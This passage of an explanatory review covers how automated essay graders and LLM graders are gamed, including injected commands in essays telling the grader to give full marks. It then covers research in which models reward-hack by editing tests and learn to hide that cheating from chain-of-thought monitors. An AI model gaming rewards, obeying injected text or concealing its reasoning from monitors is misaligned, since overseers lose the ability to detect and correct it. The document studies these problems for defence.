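Singla and colleagues proposed detectors rather than a better grader. One looks for essays in which a few words contribute an unusually large share of the score. It was about 94% accurate, even though its training had not included the trigger words used in the test. Another uses a small language model to measure how surprising the text is. On three prompts, it caught every BABEL essay and nearly every shuffled one, but only 80 to 83% of essays with clumsy synonyms.

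They then paid 20 test takers and three experts to try to fool a grader that a language-testing company was using. The detectors caught 92% of attacks such as nonsense, repetition and invented words, but only 52% of those that used bad grammar or repeated part of the question. These are harder to flag fairly, because weak writers make grammar mistakes and many honest answers begin by restating the question.

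Another defence is adversarial training, which adds fake answers with low scores to the grader's training data. Kabra and colleagues found it helped only slightly. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* reports better results for ACTA, a neural grader that the National Board of Medical Examiners uses to study the marking of short medical answers. ACTA compares each answer with answers people have already marked and gives it the mark of the closest match.

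The simulated answers copied words from the description of the patient, summarized the description, or listed the correct diagnosis alongside wrong ones. The exam's rules count this last kind of answer as incorrect. The table gives the share of simulated answers that the graders accepted as correct.

| Fake answer | ACTA, no special training | ACTA, trained on all three kinds | ACTA, trained only on the other two kinds | GPT-4 |
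|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Right and wrong answers together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

Adversarial training worked well without making ACTA noticeably worse at marking real answers. It even protected fairly well against summaries and mixed answers when the training data left them out, which may be partly because summaries share many words with the description. Training on the other two strategies didn't help at all against copied words.

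Each of GPT-4's figures comes from only 100 answers, so a measured rate of 1% could reflect a true rate of about 5%. That is too uncertain to tell whether GPT-4 did better than the specially trained ACTA on mixed answers, though its results there look impressive. GPT-4 was clearly worse than ACTA on copied words. It was right on 93 of 100 real answers.

GPT-4 sometimes mistakenly accepted a list of symptoms because they pointed to the correct diagnosis, giving the student credit for a conclusion that GPT-4 had drawn itself. A strong language model can make this mistake because it can fill the gaps in a bad answer from its own knowledge, which a grader that only counts keywords can't do.

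Programs generated all the fake answers, and the researchers warn that real test takers may behave differently. For example, a student might combine a copied phrase with a plausible guess instead of submitting random words.

### Longer answers

E-rater rewarded length. The evidence on language-model graders is mixed. *MMReview* (2025), which tests models as reviewers of scientific papers, reports that they tended to give longer papers higher scores, in a way that didn't match human reviewers' judgment.

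Results differ for pupils' essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares the scores of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with human scores. On one large set of essays, the correlation between length and score was .71 for the human raters and .47 for the model. On another set, the model's scores depended somewhat more on length than the human scores did. The more consistent problem was that models tended to grade too harshly.

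Some small models even seem to use length too little. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), a formula that converted an essay's length into a score reached an average kappa of .52, higher than any of the small language models. This result supports the critics' old complaint that agreement alone proves little, though it isn't a good reason to grade by length.

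These correlations can mislead in both directions. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six language models grade answers with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Longer answers to the same question got higher scores, with rank correlations of .60 to .74. But the answers came from two AI models whose average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868), even though one wrote 2.3 times as much as the other. The longer answers to a given question probably scored higher because they covered more of the rubric.

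That result is encouraging, but neither model was padding its answers to get a higher score, so testing the effect of padding requires adding it deliberately.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this with a grader built on GPT-5 models. The language model checks each answer for particular features, and an ordinary regression formula turns them into a score from 1 to 5. Students taking the test explain how they would handle situations such as a quarrel within a group project. The test is meant to measure skills like collaboration rather than writing. The researchers altered 545 answers and rescored them.

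| Change to the answer | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Repeated the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| Restated the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| Added a stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |

Repetition lowered the score, and restating the situation had no effect even though it made answers 77% longer. Rewriting answers with longer words and sentences made little difference. The grader resisted these tactics much better than feature-based engines did. However, both researchers work for the company that runs the test, so an independent replication would be valuable. It is also easier to build a grader that ignores style for a test that, like this one, isn't supposed to measure it.

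The stock sentence exposed the main weakness, though it added only 0.17 points and, as Walsh and Ivan note, contains some relevant content. But they tried only one sentence, and a student could memorize several. They also paired answers with the wrong questions. These misplaced answers still averaged 2.38 when both questions tested the same skill, compared with 1.69 when the skills differed. The answers varied in quality, so a carefully prepared speech about collaboration might score rather higher. Memorized material like this poses the same kind of problem as the templates in the Pearson Test of English, though apparently a milder one.

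### Essays that suit the grader

Language models can also write to a rubric far better than most students. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested language-model graders on essays from national trial exams in Estonia. On ninth graders' essays, the best model differed from the average of two human graders by 2.66 points out of 27, and two-thirds of its totals fell within the range of the human scores. The models did worse on twelfth graders' essays, which GPT-4.1 scored over four points too high on average.

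The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam, using guidance based on the public rubric, and grade them in a separate step. GPT-4.1 gave 19 of them full marks. It gave real student essays an average of 18.2, and no student essay got full marks from both human graders.

No human graded the generated essays, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they were excellent, the model was too generous to text like its own, or both. In any of these cases, we would learn very little from the score about a student who submitted such an essay. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, argues more broadly that AI writing tools challenge the assumptions behind existing scoring systems.

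### Instructions hidden in essays

A language model receives the grading rules and the student's essay as parts of the same text, and it may follow a command in the essay as if it came from the examiner. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It wouldn't work on e-rater, which can't follow instructions.

Karjus and colleagues added one sentence to the end of 100 ninth-grade essays, telling the grader to ignore its instructions and give the maximum score. GPT-4.1's scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The grading instructions didn't warn against such tricks, which made GPT-4.1 an easy target.

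Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, ran a larger test with 30 questions in four subjects, 100 student answers to each question and five models as graders. They assumed that the student didn't know the question or the rubric in advance, and so had to use the same text for every answer. Some attacks were direct commands, and others showed the grader made-up examples in which every answer, good or bad, had received full marks.

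On average, 56.9% of the attacks raised the score. Direct commands worked every time on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but less than 10% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even that rate may be too high, because Li and colleagues counted any increase as a success, and a grader's scores can vary a little by chance. The made-up examples were more effective overall and also worked on Claude. The researchers used 32 of them, which would be hard to do in a supervised exam, but a student could easily paste them into homework.

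Li and colleagues also had another language model improve an attack over several rounds, with only the resulting scores as feedback. This worked less well than commands people wrote by hand. The researchers think the scores gave the model too little information about why an attempt had failed.

A warning in the grading instructions made gaming less successful and changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1% on average. Even with the warning, gaming succeeded more than 30% of the time against most of the models, and made-up examples raised Claude's scores 40% of the time.

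Separate models that screened answers before grading did better, but their performance depended on the attack. The best, PIGuard, caught 94% of the direct commands and 78% of the made-up examples. Another caught 96% of the direct commands but only 3% of the made-up examples. With PIGuard in place, the made-up examples still succeeded about 15 to 23% of the time, assuming every flagged answer would get its honest score back.

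Language-model graders therefore resist the old, crude tricks better than e-rater or the neural graders did, at least when the model is capable and the rubric is clear. Padding and repetition gained nothing in Walsh and Ivan's test. Memorized phrases remain useful to test-takers, and detectors still tend to miss tricks their designers didn't expect.

Hidden instructions are a new weakness, and worse in one respect, because they can take a single sentence rather than a whole essay of nonsense. But a person who reads the essay can notice that sentence far more easily than a memorized paragraph.

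## How much protection came from human review?

A human reader will usually notice a page of nonsense or a command addressed to the automated grader. Whether this protects the final score depends on how the testing company resolves disagreements between the reader and the grader.

Suppose a nonsense essay gets a 5 from the machine and a 1 from a human reader, on a scale from 1 to 6. The result depends on how the company uses the machine score.

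| Design | What determines the final score | Result for the nonsense essay |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | The machine score | 5 |
| Machine, with flagged essays sent to people | The machine score, unless an advisory flags the essay | 5, or 1 if flagged |
| Average | Human and machine scores, weighted equally | 3 |
| Check score | Human scores only | 1 |

Human raters gave the average GRE issue essay from India about a 3 in 2009–10, so if the two scores were averaged, the nonsense would do as well as a typical honest essay from that group. If the machine had two-thirds of the weight, as Zhang suggests it could, the nonsense would get 3.7. Gaps this wide occurred in the 2001 experiment, where one essay repeated several paragraphs 37 times and got the highest score from e-rater and the lowest from the human readers.

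Programmes that average a human score and a machine score usually call in another human when the two differ by more than a set amount. That would catch the nonsense essay but miss smaller advantages. With equal weights and a limit of one point, gaming can raise the final score by up to half a point without triggering another review.

### The GRE's check score

Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) describe how ETS scores GRE essays. A trained human reads the essay and gives it a whole-number score, then e-rater scores it. If the two scores differ by no more than half a point, the human score is final. Otherwise a second human scores the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores. If the human scores differ by more than a point, a third human scores the essay, and ETS uses the two closest scores.

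The machine's 5 and the first reader's 1 for our nonsense essay are four points apart, so the essay goes to a second reader. The final score is the average of the two readers' scores, without the machine's. If the second reader also gives the essay a 1, the final score is 1. If the second reader gives it a 2, the final score is 1.5.

ETS had a good reason to consider averaging instead. A 2004 study used data from 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. It scored each person's essays from one sitting using various methods, then measured how close the results came to the person's official score from the other sitting, which was based on at least four human ratings.

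| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One human, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two humans | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One human combined with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

A human score combined with e-rater's score predicted the official score slightly better than two human scores did. Evidence from outside the test was less favourable to e-rater. When Powers and colleagues compared test scores with trained readers' grades for coursework, adding an early version of e-rater to one human reader raised the correlation only from .31 to .33, while adding a second human reader raised it to .38.

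ETS used e-rater's score as a check score instead of averaging it with the human score, because e-rater scored some groups differently from human raters, especially test takers from mainland China. Averaging would have passed half of each group's gap on to the official scores. ETS let e-rater and the human rater differ by only half a point, although it let two humans differ by a full point, because with that limit no group's final scores raised concerns.

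The narrow limit requires a lot of human time. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human reading. Not counting third readings, that is only about 28% fewer readings than having two people read every essay. Sending a second reader only the essays flagged by e-rater's advisories would take far fewer. In ETS's trials, the advisories flagged 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that humans had scored 0, but only about 1% and 3% of all essays. However, those zeros came from ordinary test takers, and an essay written to fool e-rater may not trigger an advisory.

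Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, tested what happens to the check score when the machine is wrong. They deliberately biased e-rater's scoring model, as if ETS had trained it on a weaker group of test takers, and the need for extra human readings rose by 5 to 8%. This is a good result for a safeguard, because it means a bad machine score mostly costs the testing company money.

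The machine still has some influence, because it determines which human scores get a second reading. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, and any reader gives it a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. If e-rater also gives it a 3, a lucky 4 leads to a second reading just as an unlucky 2 does, and the final score averages 3. If the writer games e-rater into giving a 4, the lucky 4s stand while the 2s and 3s go to a second reader, and the average rises to 3.125. Averaging the human and machine scores would have given this writer 3.5, so using e-rater only as a check removes three-quarters of the advantage gained by gaming it.

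### What human readers miss

The check score can flag an error only when e-rater and the human reader disagree. If a padded essay deserves a 3 but both give it a 4, the 4 is final. Zhang accepts that sophisticated words and long memorized passages may sway human raters as well as machines. Human grades on short timed essays are also strongly linked to length, so shared errors are a realistic worry.

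ETS's GRE raters have to pass a scoring test at the start of every session. ETS also mixes essays with known scores in among the new ones, without telling raters which these are, and dismisses raters who remain inaccurate after retraining. These measures keep raters close to ETS's standard, so if that standard gives too much credit for length, the raters would too.

AI-written essays are a harder case. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models write 2,000 essays on two GRE prompts. Both e-rater and human GRE raters scored the essays, and the human raters did not know that AI had written them.

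Human raters were much better than e-rater at recognizing weak essays. They gave 78% of the essays by Llama, an open model from 2023, a score of 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. The raters' average score was 1.82, and e-rater's was 4.04. The check score would have worked very well on these essays.

Human review would have given much less protection against the better models. GPT-4o's essays averaged 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from the human raters. The raters corrected part of e-rater's overscoring but still judged the essays competent or better, and a second reader would probably have agreed. Current models write considerably better than GPT-4o did.

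In one sense those scores were correct, since the raters were asked to judge the writing and it was decent. A score would be misleading only as a measure of someone who submitted the essay as their own. More readings can't solve that problem, so ETS relies on supervision during the test and on software that looks for borrowed text. Memorized templates pose a similar problem, and readers often miss them at first sight.

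### Questions that are harder to prepare for

ETS also began combining existing GRE topics with more specific instructions, and it calls each combination a "prompt variant." Two people might see the same argument for a policy, but one has to examine its unstated assumptions, while the other has to discuss which questions need answers to judge whether the policy will work. ETS introduced these instructions to discourage very general memorized answers and to get more essay prompts out of each topic.

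This is a sensible defence because it makes memorized essays less useful. The GRE publishes its prompts, so people can prepare for them, but a passage that suits the topic may not answer the specific question. The defence also gives the human reader something definite to look for.

The evidence is mostly about whether e-rater can score such essays. In late 2009, ETS invited people who had just finished the GRE to write for a research project and collected 17,356 usable essays on the new variants. On the issue task, e-rater's scores correlated .82 with a human rater's, compared with .77 between two human raters. On the argument task, both correlations were .74. The type of variant made no significant difference.

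The study could not show whether variants defeat memorization, because the extra essay didn't count and its writers had little reason to recite memorized text. ETS also used a single scoring formula for all the variants of a task, and I would not expect it to check strictly whether an essay answered its particular question. Human readers probably still have to enforce the instruction.

Language models can also handle variations in a prompt's instructions. The prompts that Zhong and colleagues used included such variations, for example asking for circumstances in which a recommendation would or would not be advantageous.

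### NAPLAN

Australia came close to having machines mark the writing test in NAPLAN, the national tests that pupils take in years 3, 5, 7 and 9. ACARA, the agency in charge, published a favourable evaluation of automated scoring in 2015. Under the proposals, a machine would have marked the test alone or alongside a human.

In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, Perelman (2017) criticized ACARA's evaluation, which had tested the engines on a single persuasive prompt with a convenience sample of pupils. ACARA also wrote that in the 2012 vendor comparison every engine had agreed with human markers more closely than two humans agreed with each other. Perelman refuted this with the figures for MetaMetrics' Lexile, one of the engines in ACARA's own study. On one set of answers, its quadratic weighted kappa was .67, against .85 for two humans, and it did worse than the humans on almost every measure.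 Perelman chose Lexile partly because it had performed worst, so the comparison disproves the claim about every engine but doesn't show that the best ones were unsuitable.

Perelman also argued that adding a human marker would not remove the incentive to write for the machine. If half the mark comes from software, pupils have to write for both the software and the human marker, and teachers will teach whatever raises the software's score. This is a strong argument against averaging the two scores, but a much weaker one against using the machine score only to check the human's, because the machine then contributes no marks.

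Australia had planned to have automated scoring fully in place by 2020, but Cahill and colleagues report that by 2018 it had postponed the plan indefinitely.

### Where machines decide alone

In 2013, Zhang considered automated scoring good enough to use without human scoring only where little depended on the result, as in ETS's practice TOEFL and two American college placement tests, ACCUPLACER and COMPASS. But a low placement score can mean an extra remedial course. Perelman cites a study of ACCUPLACER in which African American and Hispanic students earned higher course grades than their machine-scored essays predicted. Human review might have caught some of these cases, provided the readers did not share the bias.

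Texas adopted a version of the flagging design for its state school tests in 2024. The state's education agency said that software would score written answers first and that people would rescore about a quarter of them, including those the software scored with low confidence. Like e-rater's filters, this should help more with answers the software has trouble scoring than with answers written to suit it.

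Human readers were still central to GRE essay scoring in 2014, but it is not clear how ETS combines human and machine scores now. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for replacing the check score with a combination of the two. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* says that essays receive an e-rater score but doesn't explain how it is used. Test-preparation companies describe a second human reading when the scores disagree, and Magoosh's *Who grades the GRE essays?* implies that e-rater's score counts when they agree. If scores must still be within half a point to count as agreeing, averaging them can move the result by at most a quarter of a point, which limits the gain from gaming e-rater.

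The GRE's switch from two essays to one may matter more. According to ETS's *GRE Information Bulletin* (2026), test takers have written only one essay since September 2023. ETS researchers had found that one essay with one reader does not give a reliable score. If the 2014 procedure and its expected rate of second readings still apply, more than half of GRE writing scores now depend on one person's reading of one essay, with e-rater as the only check. Test takers can pay for a review, which may raise or lower the score.

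The TOEFL seems to have gone further. In 2013, its essay scores combined human and machine ratings. For the version introduced in January 2026, *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* states that ETS's AI engine will score the speaking and writing answers. ETS still calls human rating "a critical component" because the engine learns from human ratings, but that doesn't require a person to read each new answer.

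Outsiders have interpreted this in different ways. TOEFL Resources' *2026 TOEFL Format Revealed* suggested that AI might do all the scoring, while Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT* tells applicants that human raters and an AI engine both evaluate the answers. ETS's wording fits AI-only scoring better, at least for most answers.

That would be a considerable change from Zhang's 2013 position that machines should not decide alone when a test has serious consequences. Zhang set three conditions for changing this: the engine should be reasonably transparent, broad evidence should show early on that its scores are valid, and the testing company should be able to catch faulty scores before reporting them. These conditions apply to TOEFL because its scores affect university admission.

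## What happens when a model is penalized for what its reasoning says?

ETS kept e-rater's score out of GRE grades and used it only to decide which essays needed a second reader, so test takers had little to gain from fooling it. A company that trains AI models can likewise use a reasoning monitor only to alert people to cheating, or it can make the monitor's score part of the reward. Baker and colleagues tried both at OpenAI. The monitor was very useful for detecting cheating, but once its score affected the reward, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

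### The monitor as an alarm

In OpenAI's main training run, where the model had to add features to existing software, two tricks were widespread. The model either exited the program early or raised an exception to skip the tests. Reading the model's reasoning raised the monitor's detection rate from 40% to 93% for early exits, but only from 80% to 97% for skipped tests.

Detection improved with only a small loss of precision. Of the attempts the monitor flagged, 77% contained one of the two tricks, compared with 81% for the version that saw only actions. Some of the remaining flags were also correct, because the monitor was looking for any kind of cheating and the researchers' text search recognized only these two tricks.

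The monitor also found rarer tricks that worked only on particular tasks, such as reading the expected answers from the test files or recovering the reference solution from files that staff had forgotten to remove. The researchers say they found little cheating that the monitor had missed, but they had not yet checked systematically.

### Adding the verdict to the reward

For the second set of experiments, Baker and colleagues needed a form of cheating that a program could reliably recognize. They gave the model small codebases in which some tests failed and rewarded it for making all of them pass. The model was able to edit the tests, although its instructions told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. This measure misses other cheating, such as writing the expected answers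 into the code, but the researchers found by inspection that editing the tests was the easiest exploit to learn.

Without a penalty, the model cheated more and more as training went on. Halfway through training, GPT-4o was catching nearly all of the cheating by reading only the model's chain of thought. The unchanged monitor caught more because the model was cheating more openly.

The researchers then trained the model again with a stricter reward, given only if all the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. Throughout training, this model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first one. But it still cheated at a rate the researchers call "significant", and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the penalty did not stop "the majority of misbehavior". In one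 example, the reasoning reads like an ordinary attempt to find a bug, and the model then changes a test so that it passes regardless of what the code does.

A developer might prefer a model that cheats more if the monitor catches most of its cheating. In a hypothetical example, a model trained without the penalty cheats in 60 of 100 attempts and the monitor catches 58, while a model trained with the penalty cheats in 40 and the monitor catches 1. The penalty has cut cheating by a third, but undetected cheating has risen from 2 attempts to 39.

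Baker and colleagues also compared the penalty with using the same monitor as a filter on a finished model. The model attempted a task up to 32 times, stopping when the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the penalty worked better, producing more honest solutions without increasing cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating became much more common among the penalized model's accepted solutions, while the filter kept the rate low for the unpenalized model. By the middle of training, however, the unpenalized model often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts, although that many rejections in a row clearly show a developer that something is wrong.

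The researchers could see when the penalty stopped helping because they had a measure of cheating independent of the monitor. A developer with such a measure could stop training early and keep the benefit. Without one, the developer can't tell whether a drop in flags means the model has stopped cheating or stopped mentioning it. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong pressure on the chain of thought of advanced models, and advised "extreme caution" even with light pressure. If a company wants to show users reasoning that complies with its content rules, a separate model can write a summary, which leaves the original reasoning alone.

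### A realistic alarm and an artificial penalty

Only the first of the two sets of experiments took place under realistic conditions. In that set, the monitor was applied to OpenAI's most advanced model during an actual training run and had access to everything the model did. The penalty experiment used a weaker model that had an unusually easy way to cheat, and the monitor did not have access to the model's actions.

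The last difference matters most. A monitor that saw the model's actions would probably have caught nearly all of this cheating, because edits to a test are easy to see. OpenAI acknowledges that such simple cheating could escape detection only because the monitor read nothing but the reasoning. The experiment shows that training against a reasoning monitor can produce obfuscation, but we can't infer from it how often this would happen in a production run with a better-informed monitor.

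But training against a monitor that also sees the actions is not necessarily safe. Reasoning is most valuable to a monitor when the actions are hard to judge, for instance when a model has written thousands of lines of code. If the penalty teaches the model to stop mentioning its cheating, the monitor can rely only on the actions. In OpenAI's main run, such a monitor would have caught about 60% of the cases of the two tricks instead of 95%, even though both tricks were simple.

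### Why training can favour silence

In the penalty experiment, an honest solution and a cheat that the monitor missed earned the same reward. Baker and colleagues point out that unless a monitor catches all bad behaviour, some will remain, and it will be the kind the monitor can't see. The outcome depends on whether honest solutions or undetected cheats are easier for the model to reach. The table gives invented numbers for 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one, before the penalty has had any effect.

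| Result of the attempt | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 60 | 1 |
| Cheating that the reasoning mentions | 20 | 20 |
| Cheating that the reasoning does not mention | 2 | 2 |
| Failure | 18 | 77 |

Suppose the monitor catches all the cheating that the reasoning mentions and none of the rest. On the easy task, 60 of the 62 rewarded attempts are honest. On the hard task, only three attempts are rewarded, and two of them are silent cheats. Training makes rewarded attempts more likely, so it mostly teaches honesty on the easy task and silent cheating on the hard one, even if the model has no wish to deceive.

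A filter would also accept two cheats for every honest solution on the hard task, but filtering does not make the model more likely to cheat next time. Reinforcement learning does, and it can also change that ratio, depending on which behaviour is easier to learn. Cheating may well be easier to learn, because changing a test is much the same job in every codebase, while every honest repair is different.

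The form of the penalty probably made matters worse. A cheat that the monitor caught earned nothing, but so did an honest failure. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and q the chance that the monitor catches a cheat. If cheating always gets the tests to pass, it earns more on average than honest work whenever

1 − q > p

On a task where honest attempts succeed 1% of the time, a monitor that catches 90% of cheats still leaves cheating ten times as rewarding as honest work. If being caught also cost the model c points, cheating would be worthwhile only when

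1 − q(1 + c) > p

With a penalty of one point, the monitor would have to catch only about half of the cheats to make cheating a losing choice on the same task. A heavier penalty might therefore discourage cheating before the model finds a silent way to do it. But it would not remove the reward for a silent cheat, so training would still reinforce one if the model found it.

This mechanism also requires that the model can cheat without writing out a plan. Training is unlikely to teach a model to do silently what it can hardly do without reasoning. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports an experiment in which a small model had to solve math problems with reasoning that did not look like human-readable math. The model sometimes learned to fool the monitor. After the experimenter strengthened the monitor, the model did not learn to produce reasoning that was both unreadable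 and useful within about 4,000 training steps.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small model, and larger ones can do much more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in the institute's own summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

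### Google's accidental penalty

OpenAI designed its experiment to test whether a penalty would cause obfuscation, but Google found the same effect by accident. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that Google had unintentionally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures come from a section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

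| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that happened silently | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking-related words appeared 61% less often, but judging by the other two figures, the number of openly discussed hacks seems to have fallen much less. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features associated with them, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, or by about 10%. The model would therefore have used fewer hacking-related words even in many of the cases where it still mentioned the hack. This is only a rough estimate, because the features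 may not track the number of hacks exactly.

Google also looked at a comparable run done after it removed the "thought visibility" that had let the penalty reach the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it compares only two runs.

Hacking increased during the run despite the penalty, but it might have increased even more without it. In OpenAI's experiment, the penalized model's cheating was also "significant" but lower than it would have been without the penalty.

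The obfuscation was much less complete than in OpenAI's experiment. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so a monitor could have caught many of them. But nobody had set up Google's run to make obfuscation easy, so it is better evidence than OpenAI's experiment that the problem can arise in a company's ordinary work.

Cheng adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their chain of thought. A model with more control could presumably learn more easily to leave things out of it, but no evidence so far connects this ability to the accident.

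### Silence on unfamiliar tasks

If obfuscation stayed within the tasks where a model learned it, a developer could penalize the model's reasoning in one kind of training and still rely on its reasoning everywhere else. *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The study used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with extra information that pointed to a particular answer. The instructions told the model to ignore this information, but training rewarded the answer the information pointed to.

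| Questions | Extra information | Answer that earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Incorrect scores from a grader | The one the scores favoured |
| Facts | The user's opinion | The one that agreed with the user |
| Choosing between pieces of code | A narrow set of tests | Faulty code that passed those tests |
| Moral choices | A benefit to the user | The corrupt option |

In each run, the researchers trained a model on three of the four sets plus 800 ordinary questions, then tested it on the fourth. They left out each set in turn and repeated the training with four random seeds. During training, another language model penalized reasoning that revealed the use of the extra information. The researchers also tested the models on medical questions that none had trained on, in which the user held a false and dangerous belief.

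On the questions they had trained on, the models chose the rewarded answer nearly every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. They kept choosing such answers on the unseen set and on the medical questions, where detection also stayed near zero. The same pattern appeared when the researchers penalized only the summary that followed the reasoning.

These are large effects, but the published graphs show the clearest of four runs, so a typical run may have had a weaker effect. The extra information was also enclosed in special tags during training, and the models might have learned not to mention anything inside such tags. To check this, the researchers wrote the information into the questions as ordinary prose. Qwen3-8B still obfuscated, though less strongly, when the set left out was the code questions or the grader's scores. It did not when the set left out was users'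 opinions, and the results for the moral choices did not follow the pattern either.

The experiment also made cheating more attractive than OpenAI's did. OpenAI's model could earn the full reward with an honest solution, while these models could earn the reward for an answer only by using information they were supposed to ignore. Their very high rates of cheating therefore don't measure how often a model would cheat silently when it could succeed honestly. The questions were also simple enough that the models could cheat without reasoning about it. The experiment does show that silence learned on one task can carry over to another, at least in small models. A company that penalizes reasoning in its coding tasks might then be unable to monitor the same model when it gives medical advice.

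### The same monitor score from very different models

If a monitor raises few flags after training, the penalty might have worked. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested how much such a result reveals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on short programming problems. They based the reward mainly on one test that the model could see and kept several others hidden. When the model cheated, it usually wrote code that simply returned the answer the visible test expected.

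This kind of cheat is available immediately, so a model that uses it may settle on its answer before doing much reasoning. To measure how early this happened, the monitor cut the reasoning off partway, had the model answer at once, and repeated this four times. It scored each attempt by the share of these answers that matched the model's final answer. One version of the monitor averaged the results for five cut-off points, and the other used only the point a quarter of the way through. An attempt lost reward if it scored higher than the average for its group of eight attempts at the same problem.

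Zhou and Tao ran each version three times, changing only the random seed. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

| Monitor in training | Cheating at the end of each run | Median monitor score |
|---|---|---|
| Five cut-off points | 16%, 88%, 94% | 0 in all three |
| One cut-off point | 9%, 13%, 93% | 0 in all three |
| None | 98% | 1 |

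The median score was zero in all six monitored runs, although cheating ranged from 9% to 94%. In the runs with heavy cheating, the models produced the same kind of faulty code as before, but their reasoning now didn't reach the answer until after the cut-off. Averages were no more helpful, because with one cut-off point the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score.

These monitors were weak even before training. They scored 0.75 and 0.73 at telling cheating from honest work, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that read the reasoning and the code scored 0.505, so the researchers did not use it in training. Their results therefore concern monitors that measure the timing of an answer, and a monitor that reads the reasoning might behave differently.

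Training against a detector doesn't always lead to obfuscation, either. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that look for deception in a model's internal activity, using coding problems where cheating also arose naturally. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, the model behaved honestly when the penalty was large enough and another term in the training kept it close enough to its original behaviour. Zhou and Tao kept that term very weak, a setting in which cheating and evasion are common.

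The monitor could not distinguish the runs with little cheating from the others. The researchers could tell them apart only by running the hidden tests, which were not used in the reward.

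## How much pressure on the reasoning does it take to do damage?

The penalties at OpenAI and Google applied directly to what the models wrote while thinking. AI companies now try to avoid this, but weaker pressure can still reach the reasoning. A bug can expose the reasoning to a grader, and training on grades for the answers alone can also change the reasoning. To find out whether that does harm, a developer first needs a way to measure it.

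### A score for monitorability

Zhou and Tao's experiment showed that counting flags isn't enough, so researchers need tests with known answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced 13 such tests. In each, a model does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. For example, the researchers may add a hint to the task and ask the monitor whether it influenced the model's answer. Other tests ask which method the model used on a maths problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

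The paper's score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating (or whatever the monitor is looking for) that the monitor catches. The true negative rate is the share of innocent attempts that it lets pass. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and lets 90% of the innocent attempts pass scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

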